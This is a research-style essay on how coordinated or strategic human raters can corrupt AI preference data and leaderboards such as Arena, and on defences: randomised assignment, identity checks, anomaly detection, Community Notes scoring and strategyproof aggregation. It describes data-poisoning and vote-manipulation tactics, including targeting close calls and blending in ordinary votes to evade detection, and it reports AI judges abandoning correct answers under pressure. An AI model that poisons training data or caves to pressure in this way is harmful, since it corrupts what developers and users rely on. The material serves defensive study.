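Raters in paid projects may be able to recognise gold questions. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017) point out in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* that workers who compare their tasks can infer which ones are tests, then answer those carefully and rush through the rest. Students who grade one another's work can do this especially easily, because they can talk to each other and an unusual assignment is easy to describe. The paper presents this as an argument against gold questions and doesn't measure how often it happens.

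Raters can identify gold questions that appear more often than others by comparing their tasks. Suppose a project has 9,500 ordinary questions and gives each rater a random 95 of them, plus the same five gold questions. Two raters who compare their tasks will find about six questions in common, and five of those will be gold.

Now suppose the organiser draws each rater's five gold questions from a pool of 500. Two raters will have about one question in common on average, and the chance that a shared question is gold is only 5%, the same as for any other question. In general, if each rater sees $g$ of $G$ gold questions and $n$ of $N$ ordinary ones, overlap reveals nothing as long as

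$$\frac{g}{G} = \frac{n}{N}$$

The organiser needs 500 known answers instead of five, which is a disadvantage because preference data rarely has many. Raters may also remember a question if they learn that they failed it, so the organiser has to keep replacing gold questions.

Spot checks after raters submit their ratings avoid this problem, but de Alfaro and colleagues show that the supervisor's work then grows in proportion to the number of raters. With their tree of raters, the supervisor's work stays the same no matter how many raters join, as long as raters can't copy from the layer above.

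### Talking outside the platform

Organisers can control what raters see on the screen, but not what they tell each other in a chat group. Sealing votes until everyone has submitted one prevents raters from copying a running tally. A cryptographic commitment is a stronger version. Raters can't change their votes after submitting them, and nobody else can read the votes until all the raters reveal them together.

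*AVeCQ* (Damle, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2023), a system for anonymous crowd work, also ties each answer cryptographically to one worker's payment account, so a worker who intercepts another's submission can't hand it in and collect the money. But neither technique stops one worker from telling another what to answer before either has submitted.

Random assignment makes such conversations less useful. In the project with 9,500 questions, two friends would share only about 1% of their questions, so they could seldom swap answers. To coordinate, they would have to agree on a rule that works for any question, such as choosing the longer answer or favouring a model they can recognise, and random assignment gives less protection against that.

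Coordination is harder to detect when two raters have only one question in common, because the organiser has almost nothing to compare. An organiser who suspects two raters could secretly give both of them the same 20 questions. If careful raters independently agree 68% of the time, their chance of agreeing on all 20 is about 1 in 2,200. A perfect match would be strong evidence of coordination, but it wouldn't show that the raters had talked, since both might have copied the same chatbot.

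Raters can contact each other especially easily on a public discussion server. Arena used to run its video comparisons on Discord, where people could see and vote on videos that others had requested. Since the comparisons moved to Arena's own site, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This stops a group from voting together on one comparison, but it also means Arena can't compare several people's opinions of the same videos.

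### Choosing what to rate

Coordinated raters do more damage when they can choose their tasks. Suppose 10% of a project's raters are working together, and three people rate each of 1,000 pairs of answers. The group supplies 300 of the 3,000 ratings. If its members can choose their pairs, they can put two people on each of 150 pairs and decide the majority every time. Under random assignment, they would have a majority on only about 28 pairs, and they couldn't choose which ones.

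Random assignment does not change the total number of dishonest ratings, so it is most useful when the organiser takes a majority vote on each pair. It helps less when a reward model learns from every rating separately.

On Arena, visitors can't choose which models they get in a blind battle, but they can write their own prompts and skip battles. Because models are selected randomly, a dishonest voter who wants to promote one model has to go through many battles that don't include it. Min and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the target model never appeared. Voting only for the target had no effect in that case, but voting in the other battles still raised it by five or six places.

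How often Arena selects each model also matters. In September 2025, according to LMArena (2025), models with high or uncertain scores appeared more often. By the following spring, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) described equal chances as typical, though Arena still gave extra battles to some new and leading models. The current rules keep equal chances as the norm and allow adjustments for ranking integrity and user experience.

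New models are especially exposed if they appear more often, because each vote makes up a larger share of their record. Fifty dishonest votes would be nearly 5% of the total for a model with 1,000 honest votes, but only about 0.1% for one with 50,000.

Arena has also begun collecting votes from people who didn't come to compare models. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into blind battles, and in May it began counting those votes. Arena says the benefit is more votes, not better security. But dishonest voters can't choose which chats become battles, so casting votes this way is slower for them than using the voting page.

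Arena found that voters in these battles favoured models from the same organisation as the model they had just chatted with. The names were hidden, but the earlier conversation apparently still influenced the vote. Arena now estimates this advantage and removes it from the scores, along with a bias towards the answer on the left.

### Holding several accounts

A limit on votes per account means little if one person can open hundreds of accounts. Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

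$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of battles or votes and $m$ is the number allowed per account. The three costs are for opening an account, for each battle or vote, and for building the classifier. The brackets round up to a whole number of accounts.

Without any defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier. Suppose the site requires a login that costs $5 and allows 100 battles per account. The 18,000 battles needed to move a model from fifth to fourth place would then require 180 accounts, adding $900 to the cost. Requiring a phone number or another credential that is hard to get in bulk would raise the price further, and most honest visitors already have one. Tests designed to stop automated programs add a small cost to every battle.

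Rejecting repeated prompts is a weaker defence than its estimated cost to attackers suggests. Huang and colleagues estimate that a classifier for each new prompt costs about $2.20, which would add nearly $40,000 over 18,000 battles. But Min and colleagues' classifier recognised models from their answers to prompts it had never seen, so a determined voter may not have to pay for a new classifier each time.

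Before Huang and colleagues' research, Arena had rate limits, bot protection and some detection of malicious users. During the research, it was adding logins and more bot tests. In its FAQ, Arena still invites visitors to cast as many votes as they like. A strict limit on votes would also affect honest people who want to vote often.

### Detecting suspicious votes

A site can use statistics to look for coordinated raters without knowing who owns each account. Huang and colleagues compared each user's votes with the usual pattern and flagged voting that would be very unlikely from an honest user. This caught simulated attackers who promoted their target and voted at random in other battles, but it missed attackers who followed the public ranking in those battles, because their votes looked ordinary.

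Publishing a slightly altered ranking makes it easier to catch attackers who copy it, because they also copy its errors. Larger errors improve detection but make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

Most accounts also cast too few votes to establish much of a pattern. The data that Huang and colleagues used covered about 477,000 users, who averaged 3.5 votes each. If all those users were honest, testing every account at the 1% threshold they used would still flag nearly 4,800 people. An attacker who spreads votes over many accounts is hard to distinguish from a crowd of occasional visitors. Huang and colleagues concede that it would be almost impossible to stop someone who could afford to hire many real people.

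Min and colleagues had similar results. Temporarily suspending accounts that made the same choice for 100 battles in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy. The statistical test worked against a more sophisticated strategy until the simulated attackers mixed in some ordinary votes. The detection rate then fell to 20%, and the attackers lost less than 15% of their gain.

Another defense discarded individual votes that contradicted a model's past record. Its strictest version removed any vote for a model expected to lose at least 70% of the time. The most effective strategies still raised a model six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the mildest version. The filter also removes honest votes. If model A normally beats model B 75% of the time, the strictest version would discard every new vote for B and make A appear unbeatable.

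In September 2025, Arena added a filter for users with statistically unusual voting patterns. It said the filter was meant to remove arbitrary votes, such as those from people who don't judge the answers, but a coordinated group's votes may be much less arbitrary. In January 2026, Arena also began applying its filter for revealed model names more consistently across all votes.

### Requiring agreement across viewpoints

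Community Notes, the system on X that adds context to misleading posts, uses another defence against organised groups. Contributors write and rate notes under aliases. X shows a note to the public only if people who have tended to disagree in the past both find it helpful. The core of the scoring formula predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + b_u + b_n + f_u f_n$$

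Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $b_u$ is the user's general leniency, and $b_n$ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The system estimates the user's viewpoint, $f_u$, and the note's, $f_n$, from past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term explains most of the ratings and $b_n$ stays low. A hundred accounts with the same viewpoint therefore add much less to a note's score than they would in a simple count.

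The rule is less effective against a group whose accounts have built up records on both sides. Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one, because accounts on only one side can make the two sides appear to disagree. The aliases protect contributors from people who dislike their ratings, but do not reveal whether one person controls several accounts.

X began letting AI programs write notes in 2025, with people still rating them. A developer that trains such a program on the ratings could reward it for a high $b_n$ instead of a high share of favourable ratings, so that it learns to satisfy both sides. The program would also learn any mistake that both sides share. This method would do little to stop a group of dishonest raters on questions about medicine or programming, because they may not share a political viewpoint.

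### Proving a vote to a buyer

Someone who buys votes needs a way to check that the sellers voted as promised. Arena makes this easier by naming the models immediately after each vote, so a seller can photograph the result as proof. The site could withhold the names or show them only in a summary of many votes, but visitors may enjoy finding out which model they preferred, and the site depends on their goodwill.

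Published data can also let vote sellers prove to buyers how they voted. Arena releases some of its votes with the prompts, outcomes and model names. The release omits voters' names, but people can recognise their own prompts, and so could a buyer who knew a prompt in advance. Releasing only totals would prevent this but make the ranking harder for outside researchers to audit. Releasing a random sample is a compromise, because sellers can't count on their own votes being in it.

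Publishing only the totals can still reveal individual votes in a small group. If five raters judge an answer and the organiser reports a unanimous result, everyone knows how all five voted. If a buyer pays two of three raters to support an answer and it loses, the buyer knows that at least one of the two broke the deal. In a crowd of thousands, one vote hardly changes the result, so a rater who sells a vote can take the money and vote honestly without much risk of being caught.

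An organiser of paid ratings could let raters secretly change their votes until a deadline, so that a photograph of a vote wouldn't prove that it was the one counted. This doesn't work if the vote buyer controls the rater's account, and it doesn't suit Arena as long as voters learn the models' names straight away. It is also hard to combine with cryptographic commitments, which are designed to prevent changes. The organiser would have to let raters replace one sealed vote with another without outsiders being able to tell.

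Letting raters check their pay creates a similar conflict, because evidence that the organiser scored an answer correctly may also show what the answer was. Raters could instead check the total for a large batch, which would reveal less about any one vote.

### Hiding raters while keeping track of them

Many of these defences require the organiser to know more about the raters. Identity checks limit multiple accounts, and detecting unusual patterns requires a history of each person's ratings. But recording more about raters also means that more can leak to the rated party. Huang and colleagues also warn that people may use Arena differently once they have to log in and no longer feel anonymous.

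Replacing names with codes is only a partial solution. Damle and colleagues explain that someone who follows the same code across many tasks can build a detailed profile and may eventually identify the worker. In their example, a worker named Bob reveals his racial background in one task, and the customer then excludes him from others. They therefore aim for unlinkability, meaning that nobody can tell whether the same worker completed two tasks.

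Unlinkability makes raters safer, but it prevents an organiser from noticing when one rater's answers always match another's. It also makes careless raters hard to exclude, because a quality score depends on past work.

*AVeCQ* keeps a score for each worker but hides the worker's history. A registration authority checks each worker's identity and issues a certificate, so that one person can't register as many workers. The customer updates a worker's encrypted score without seeing it. For the next task, the worker shows that the score is high enough by using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing else. The system also detects workers who try to reuse an old score after a bad result. In a prototype, labelling images with 39 workers took less than eight minutes, so the cryptography seems practical for small projects.

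However, scoring each worker individually isn't enough to detect coordination. If the customer scores workers by comparing their answers with the majority's, members of a group that controls the majority would earn high scores. Finding such a group requires comparing workers' answers across tasks, which unlinkability is meant to prevent.

A simpler compromise is to identify each rater by one code for as long as they work on the project. Only the organiser can trace the codes, and the organiser divides the information among different people.

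| Who | What they see | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|
| Registration staff | Names and lasting codes | Ratings |
| Quality-control staff | Lasting codes and each code's rating history | Names |
| Model developer | Ratings, with new codes for each batch | Names and lasting codes |

If the ratings under two codes match suspiciously often, the quality-control staff can investigate without knowing who the raters are. They need the registration staff only to check whether both codes belong to one person or to stop someone from rejoining under a new code. The developer can still compare raters within a batch, but can't easily follow anyone from one batch to the next.

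The raters still have to trust the organiser not to combine the records, which is easier when an outside vendor holds the names and the developer has no right to request them.

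## How far can coordinated raters change the trained model?

A dishonest vote affects users only if it changes the scores that the reward model learns. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, though they shrink the differences between scores. Votes that all favour the same kind of answer add up, so it takes far fewer of them to change which answer scores higher.

### Scattered and one-way errors

Suppose a share $q$ of honest votes would go to a particular answer. If someone flips a random share $s$ of all the votes, the answer's share becomes

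$$q_{\text{scattered}} = (1-s)q + s(1-q)$$

If a share $s$ of the raters always vote for that answer instead, its share becomes

$$q_{\text{one-way}} = (1-s)q + s$$

An answer with 45% of the honest votes gets 46% after 10% of votes are flipped at random, and still loses. If 10% of the raters instead coordinate to vote for it, it gets 50.5% and wins. Random flips are not expected to reverse a result until they reach half of the votes, while a coordinated group needs only a share of $(0.5-q)/(1-q)$ of the raters, where $q$ is the answer's share of the honest votes.

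| Honest votes for the answer | Coordinated share of raters that makes it win |
|---|---|
| 48% | 4% |
| 45% | 9% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 30% | 29% |

The group can also limit itself to a narrow topic. Suppose 10% of the raters coordinate only on the 2% of pairs in which one answer recommends a certain brand. If honest votes on those pairs split evenly, the brand gets 55% of the votes, and its answers score 0.20 higher. The group has changed only about one label in 1,000, because half of its votes on those pairs would have gone to the brand anyway. A system that picks the highest-scoring of several otherwise equal answers would then recommend the brand every time. A real reward model might not learn such a rare pattern so accurately, but the overall share of bad labels is a poor measure of the harm they can do.

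### What random flips do to a reward model

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly flipped up to half of the labels in 160,800 comparisons published by Anthropic, then trained reward models on them. Wu measured the "reward signal", the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in a separate test set. It halved when Wu flipped 16.3% of the labels for an 86-million-parameter model and 32.6% for a 2-billion-parameter model. The formula for scattered errors gives a similar result. If honest votes would split 70 to 30, flipping a quarter of them produces a 60 to 40 split and cuts the score gap from 0.85 to 0.41.

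The damage comes from changes in how the reward model ranks answers, not from smaller gaps by themselves. If every gap halved, the ranking would stay the same, and the developer could double the scores to restore the gaps. Wu also measured changes in the ranking, and these are the results for the smaller model.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost on test pairs | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
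|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the answer people chose gets the higher score. Most of the change at 10% corruption doesn't show up in accuracy, because about 6% of the pairs went from right to wrong while about 5% went from wrong to right. Wu calls accuracy "virtually unchanged", which is fair for small amounts of corruption. But the clean model was only about 17 points better than guessing, and the model trained with 30% corruption lost a quarter of that advantage.

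The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps left the signal largely intact, but flipping the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Raters who want to do damage could therefore concentrate on close calls, where a dissenting vote also looks least suspicious.

To see how bad labels affect the answers a system gives, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, let each reward model pick the best, and scored the picks with the clean reward model. The picks' advantage over random answers shrank as more labels were flipped. It disappeared at 50%, as expected, because labels with half of them flipped contain no information. Even so, the reward model at 50% gave its picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the system was improving.

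Wu flipped labels either at random or on easy or hard pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how few coordinated votes would be enough to change the trained model. Its thresholds of one-sixth and one-third are not safe limits for a group that pushes in one direction, and they may not apply to much larger reward models.

Methods that correct for random errors can make one-way errors worse. A simple correction assumes that a known share of votes is wrong and solves the scattered-error formula for $q$. Suppose a coordinated 10% of raters have turned an even split into 55%. A developer who mistakes this for 10% random flips would adjust the figure to 56.25%, farther from the true 50%.

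### Would raters notice a changed label?

Labels can also change after honest raters submit them, through tampering or a software fault. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

Raters may confirm choices they never made, so asking them to confirm their labels may not be a reliable safeguard. Wu had 50 people on Prolific each compare 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, the next page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, it showed the answer they had rejected. Raters pointed out only 18 of these 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people pointed out none.

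The written reasons suggest that some people who didn't object to a swap still remembered their choice. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, people's reasons matched the answer they had chosen, although they didn't mention the swap. In another 21%, they praised details of the answer they had rejected. Most of the remaining reasons were too vague to classify. The page showed only one answer, and people might catch more swaps if they saw both.

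A better check is to show raters the same pair again later, in a new random order and without the recorded choice. People often change their minds about close calls, so a single mismatch would prove little, but far more mismatches than usual in a batch would suggest that something had altered the labels. This check helps detect tampering with honest raters' votes, but a dishonest rater can pass it by repeating the dishonest choice.

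AI judges don't solve the problem, because they often give in to pressure. Nine of the 15 models that Wu tested almost always objected when calmly told that they had picked a different answer from the one they chose. Some of them apparently relied on their own written explanations to notice the error. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 1.5% of the time with its explanation and 51.7% of the time without it. But when the experimenter said that the other answer was much better and asked the judge to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time.

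### How one rater can gain by exaggerating

A strategic rater gives a false report to influence the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two raters and two features, which could be detail and warmth. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, while answer B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth.

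| Reported value | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, honest | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second rater, honest | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total with honest reports | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| First rater, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false report | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A method that maximises total satisfaction picks A if both raters are honest. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, the method picks B, which that rater prefers but which lowers the two raters' total satisfaction.

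Kleine Buening and colleagues warn in their abstract that a single strategic rater can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment" under existing methods. Their proof concerns one method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates each rater's preferences separately and then combines them. In the proof, the strategic rater claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody really cares about but that their favoured answer has. This works only if the other raters' preferences are so weak that one exaggerated claim matches all of them combined. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it doesn't mean that one rater in 1,000 can usually take over a model.

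Ordinary RLHF leaves less room for exaggeration because it pools votes without recording who cast them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model, pooled training serves people as well on average as following a randomly chosen rater on each question. Each rater's influence is then limited to their share of the votes. If an honest vote always goes to the answer the rater prefers, no rater can gain by lying.

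Real raters don't always choose the same answer, so a rater can exaggerate a preference somewhat by choosing it every time. If ten raters would each choose answer A 60% of the time, and one of them instead chooses it every time, A's overall share rises to 64%. The theorem also assumes that the training questions are typical of those the model will later answer, and that a weighted sum of known features can describe everyone's preferences.

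### What it costs to make lying pointless

A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with $k$ raters can do $k$ times worse than the best policy.

The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule that can elect any of three or more options and never rewards lying must always follow one fixed voter. Suppose five raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Following one rater produces a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice produces 4.95. Picking the rater at random doesn't help, because each would choose their own favourite.

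This is a worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that random-rater rules can, in theory, do extremely badly when a few people feel strongly about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They tested such a rule on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers (the last from 2,387 raters). The rule lost only a limited share of the best possible value because the data contained no such lopsided disagreements. Some people still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

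### Taking the median

Medians limit how much a rater can gain by exaggerating. If five raters score an answer 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the two with the highest scores report 1 instead, the median stays at 0.5.

| Raters who report 1 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| One | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Two | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Three | 0.78 | 1 |

Once a majority coordinates, the median protects less well than the mean. A minority can also move the median when honest scores are spread out. If a share $c$ of the raters report the maximum, the median moves to the point $0.5/(1-c)$ of the way up the ranking of honest scores. With 20% coordinating, that is the 62.5th percentile. For a choice between two answers, the median is the same as a majority vote, so it adds no protection.

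The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, applies the median to raters' estimated preferences instead of to single votes:

1. It estimates from each rater's comparisons how much that rater values each feature of an answer.
2. It works out a range of plausible values around each estimate, since the data are limited.
3. It takes the median across raters, one feature at a time, for the values in those ranges.
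4. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

With perfect knowledge of the reported preferences, no single rater could gain by lying. With limited data, the possible gain is at most proportional to

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

ignoring a logarithmic term. Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, and $\kappa$ is larger when a rater's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Collecting four times as many similar comparisons from each rater halves the limit.

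The method avoids the $k$-times-worse result by assuming that a policy can set every feature independently of the others. This assumption is hard to satisfy, because an answer can't be both very detailed and very short. The method also assumes that preferences are a weighted sum of features known in advance.

The policy is supposed to approach the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. That requires the median to approach the average, which may not happen if opinions are lopsided. If 60% of raters value humour at −1 and 40% value it at +3, the average is +0.6 but the median stays at −1 however many raters join. The method would then avoid humour even though humour would increase total satisfaction.

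### Do the guarantees cover coalitions?

The guarantees from Kleine Buening and colleagues and from Wojtowicz and colleagues apply when one rater lies and everyone else's reports stay fixed. They don't cover coalitions, and a simple vote trade shows why. Suppose three raters decide whether a model should use humour and whether it should give long explanations.

| Rater | Humour | Long explanations |
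|---|---|---|
| Ann | Strongly for | Mildly for |
| Ben | Mildly against | Strongly against |
| Cara | Against | For |

If everyone votes honestly, humour loses two to one and long explanations win two to one, so Ann and Ben each get their way only on the question they care less about. If Ann instead votes against long explanations and Ben votes for humour, both results flip, and each gets what they care about most. The same trade works against a feature-by-feature median. It also works when the organiser follows a random rater, because it raises the chance of the results Ann and Ben care about most.

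On a single question with a numerical scale, the median is harder for sincere raters to exploit together. In the example with five scores, the raters at 0.6 and 0.7 want a higher result, but they are already above the median, so they need someone at 0.5 or below to report a higher score. That would move the result further from that person's own view, though a rater who has been bribed may accept this.

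### Weighting raters by past accuracy

An organiser who later learns which answers customers preferred can give more influence to the raters who predicted this well. In Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, raters state how likely one answer is to be preferred. After each round, the organiser multiplies each rater's weight by

$$1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error}$$

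where $\alpha$ controls how quickly weights fall. Squared error rewards honest forecasts. A rater who thinks answer A has a 70% chance expects an error of 0.21 by reporting 70%, and 0.30 by exaggerating to 100%.

The weights can take a long time to separate good raters from bad ones. With five raters and 100 rounds, the recommended $\alpha$ is about 0.12. A rater with an average error of 0.1 would finish with about 3.4 times the weight of one with an average error of 0.2. If rounds are weekly, as Hao and Duan suggest they might be, the 100 rounds would take nearly two years. They tested the method only with randomly generated preferences and outcomes.

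Every rater's weight starts at 1 and can only fall. In the five-rater example, even the better rater ends at about 0.3, so a bad rater who rejoined under a new name with a weight of 1 would have more than three times as much influence as that rater. To prevent this, the organiser would have to recognise returning raters or start newcomers with a low weight.

Hao and Duan's guarantee assumes that raters want as much influence as possible over the whole period. A rater or coordinated group that wants a particular result might instead forecast honestly for months, then use the accumulated weight to get it. The method also rewards raters for predicting what customers will like, so if customers like flattery, it gives more weight to raters who predict that.

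Two results about medians seem to contradict each other because they assume that raters want different things. Hao and Duan prove that the median does not keep raters honest, because raters who want their own number to become the median will copy one another. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, raters care about how the trained model behaves and do not value matching the median for its own sake.

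### Charging groups for their influence

Payments can also discourage exaggeration if raters are customers who want a shared model to suit them. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that pay a provider to train one model for all of them. Each group reports its size and preferences. The paper shows that groups usually gain by exaggerating if the provider doesn't charge for influence. For example, a group might report that its least favorite answer is worth even less to it than it really is.

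Their solution extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule from economics, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. In the example with detail and warmth, the first rater's lie raises their own benefit by 0.25 but lowers the second rater's by 0.5, so a charge of 0.5 makes the lie unprofitable. Unlike payment for agreement, this charge doesn't depend on whether reports match.

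Sun and colleagues model each group as a single participant, so their guarantee doesn't cover groups that lie together. Such a coalition can be very effective under the standard VCG rule. Suppose two groups each value option B at 1, while a third values option A at 3. Honest reports lead to A. If the first two both claim that B is worth 4, B wins by 8 to 3. Neither pays anything, because the other's report alone would have been enough for B to win.

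Charges also don't suit ordinary annotation work, where the developer pays the raters. They make more sense when hospitals or departments have budgets and a stake in the result.

### If raters can see each other's votes

Under these methods, seeing the votes doesn't give a lone rater a new reason to lie, because their guarantees hold whatever the other raters report. Peer prediction, by contrast, stops rewarding honesty once raters know the reports that determine their pay.

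| Method | Does honesty still pay for a lone rater who sees the votes? | Records the organiser needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled votes | Yes, if raters always choose the answer they prefer | None for each rater |
| Median of estimated preferences | Nearly, given enough data | Each rater's votes within one training batch |
| Weighting by past accuracy | Yes, if the rater wants lasting influence | One identity for each rater across many rounds |
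| Charges for influence | Yes | The identity of each group that pays |

Only weighting by past accuracy needs a long history of each rater's work. The median method can use a new code for each rater in every batch, as long as the batch contains enough of that rater's comparisons. But both methods, like pooled voting, are vulnerable to one person holding several accounts, so the organiser still has to check identities when raters register.

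Honest raters may still change their minds after seeing what others chose, and none of these methods can recover the judgments they would have made alone. Visible votes also help coalitions enforce their agreements. In the vote trade, Ben does best if Ann keeps her promise and he breaks his, because the model then avoids both humour and long explanations. Ann can't tell whether he will vote as agreed, so she has good reason to refuse the trade if the votes stay hidden. The two groups that exaggerate under VCG face a similar risk. If one reports honestly, B still wins, but the other has to pay 2 for an option worth only 1 to it.
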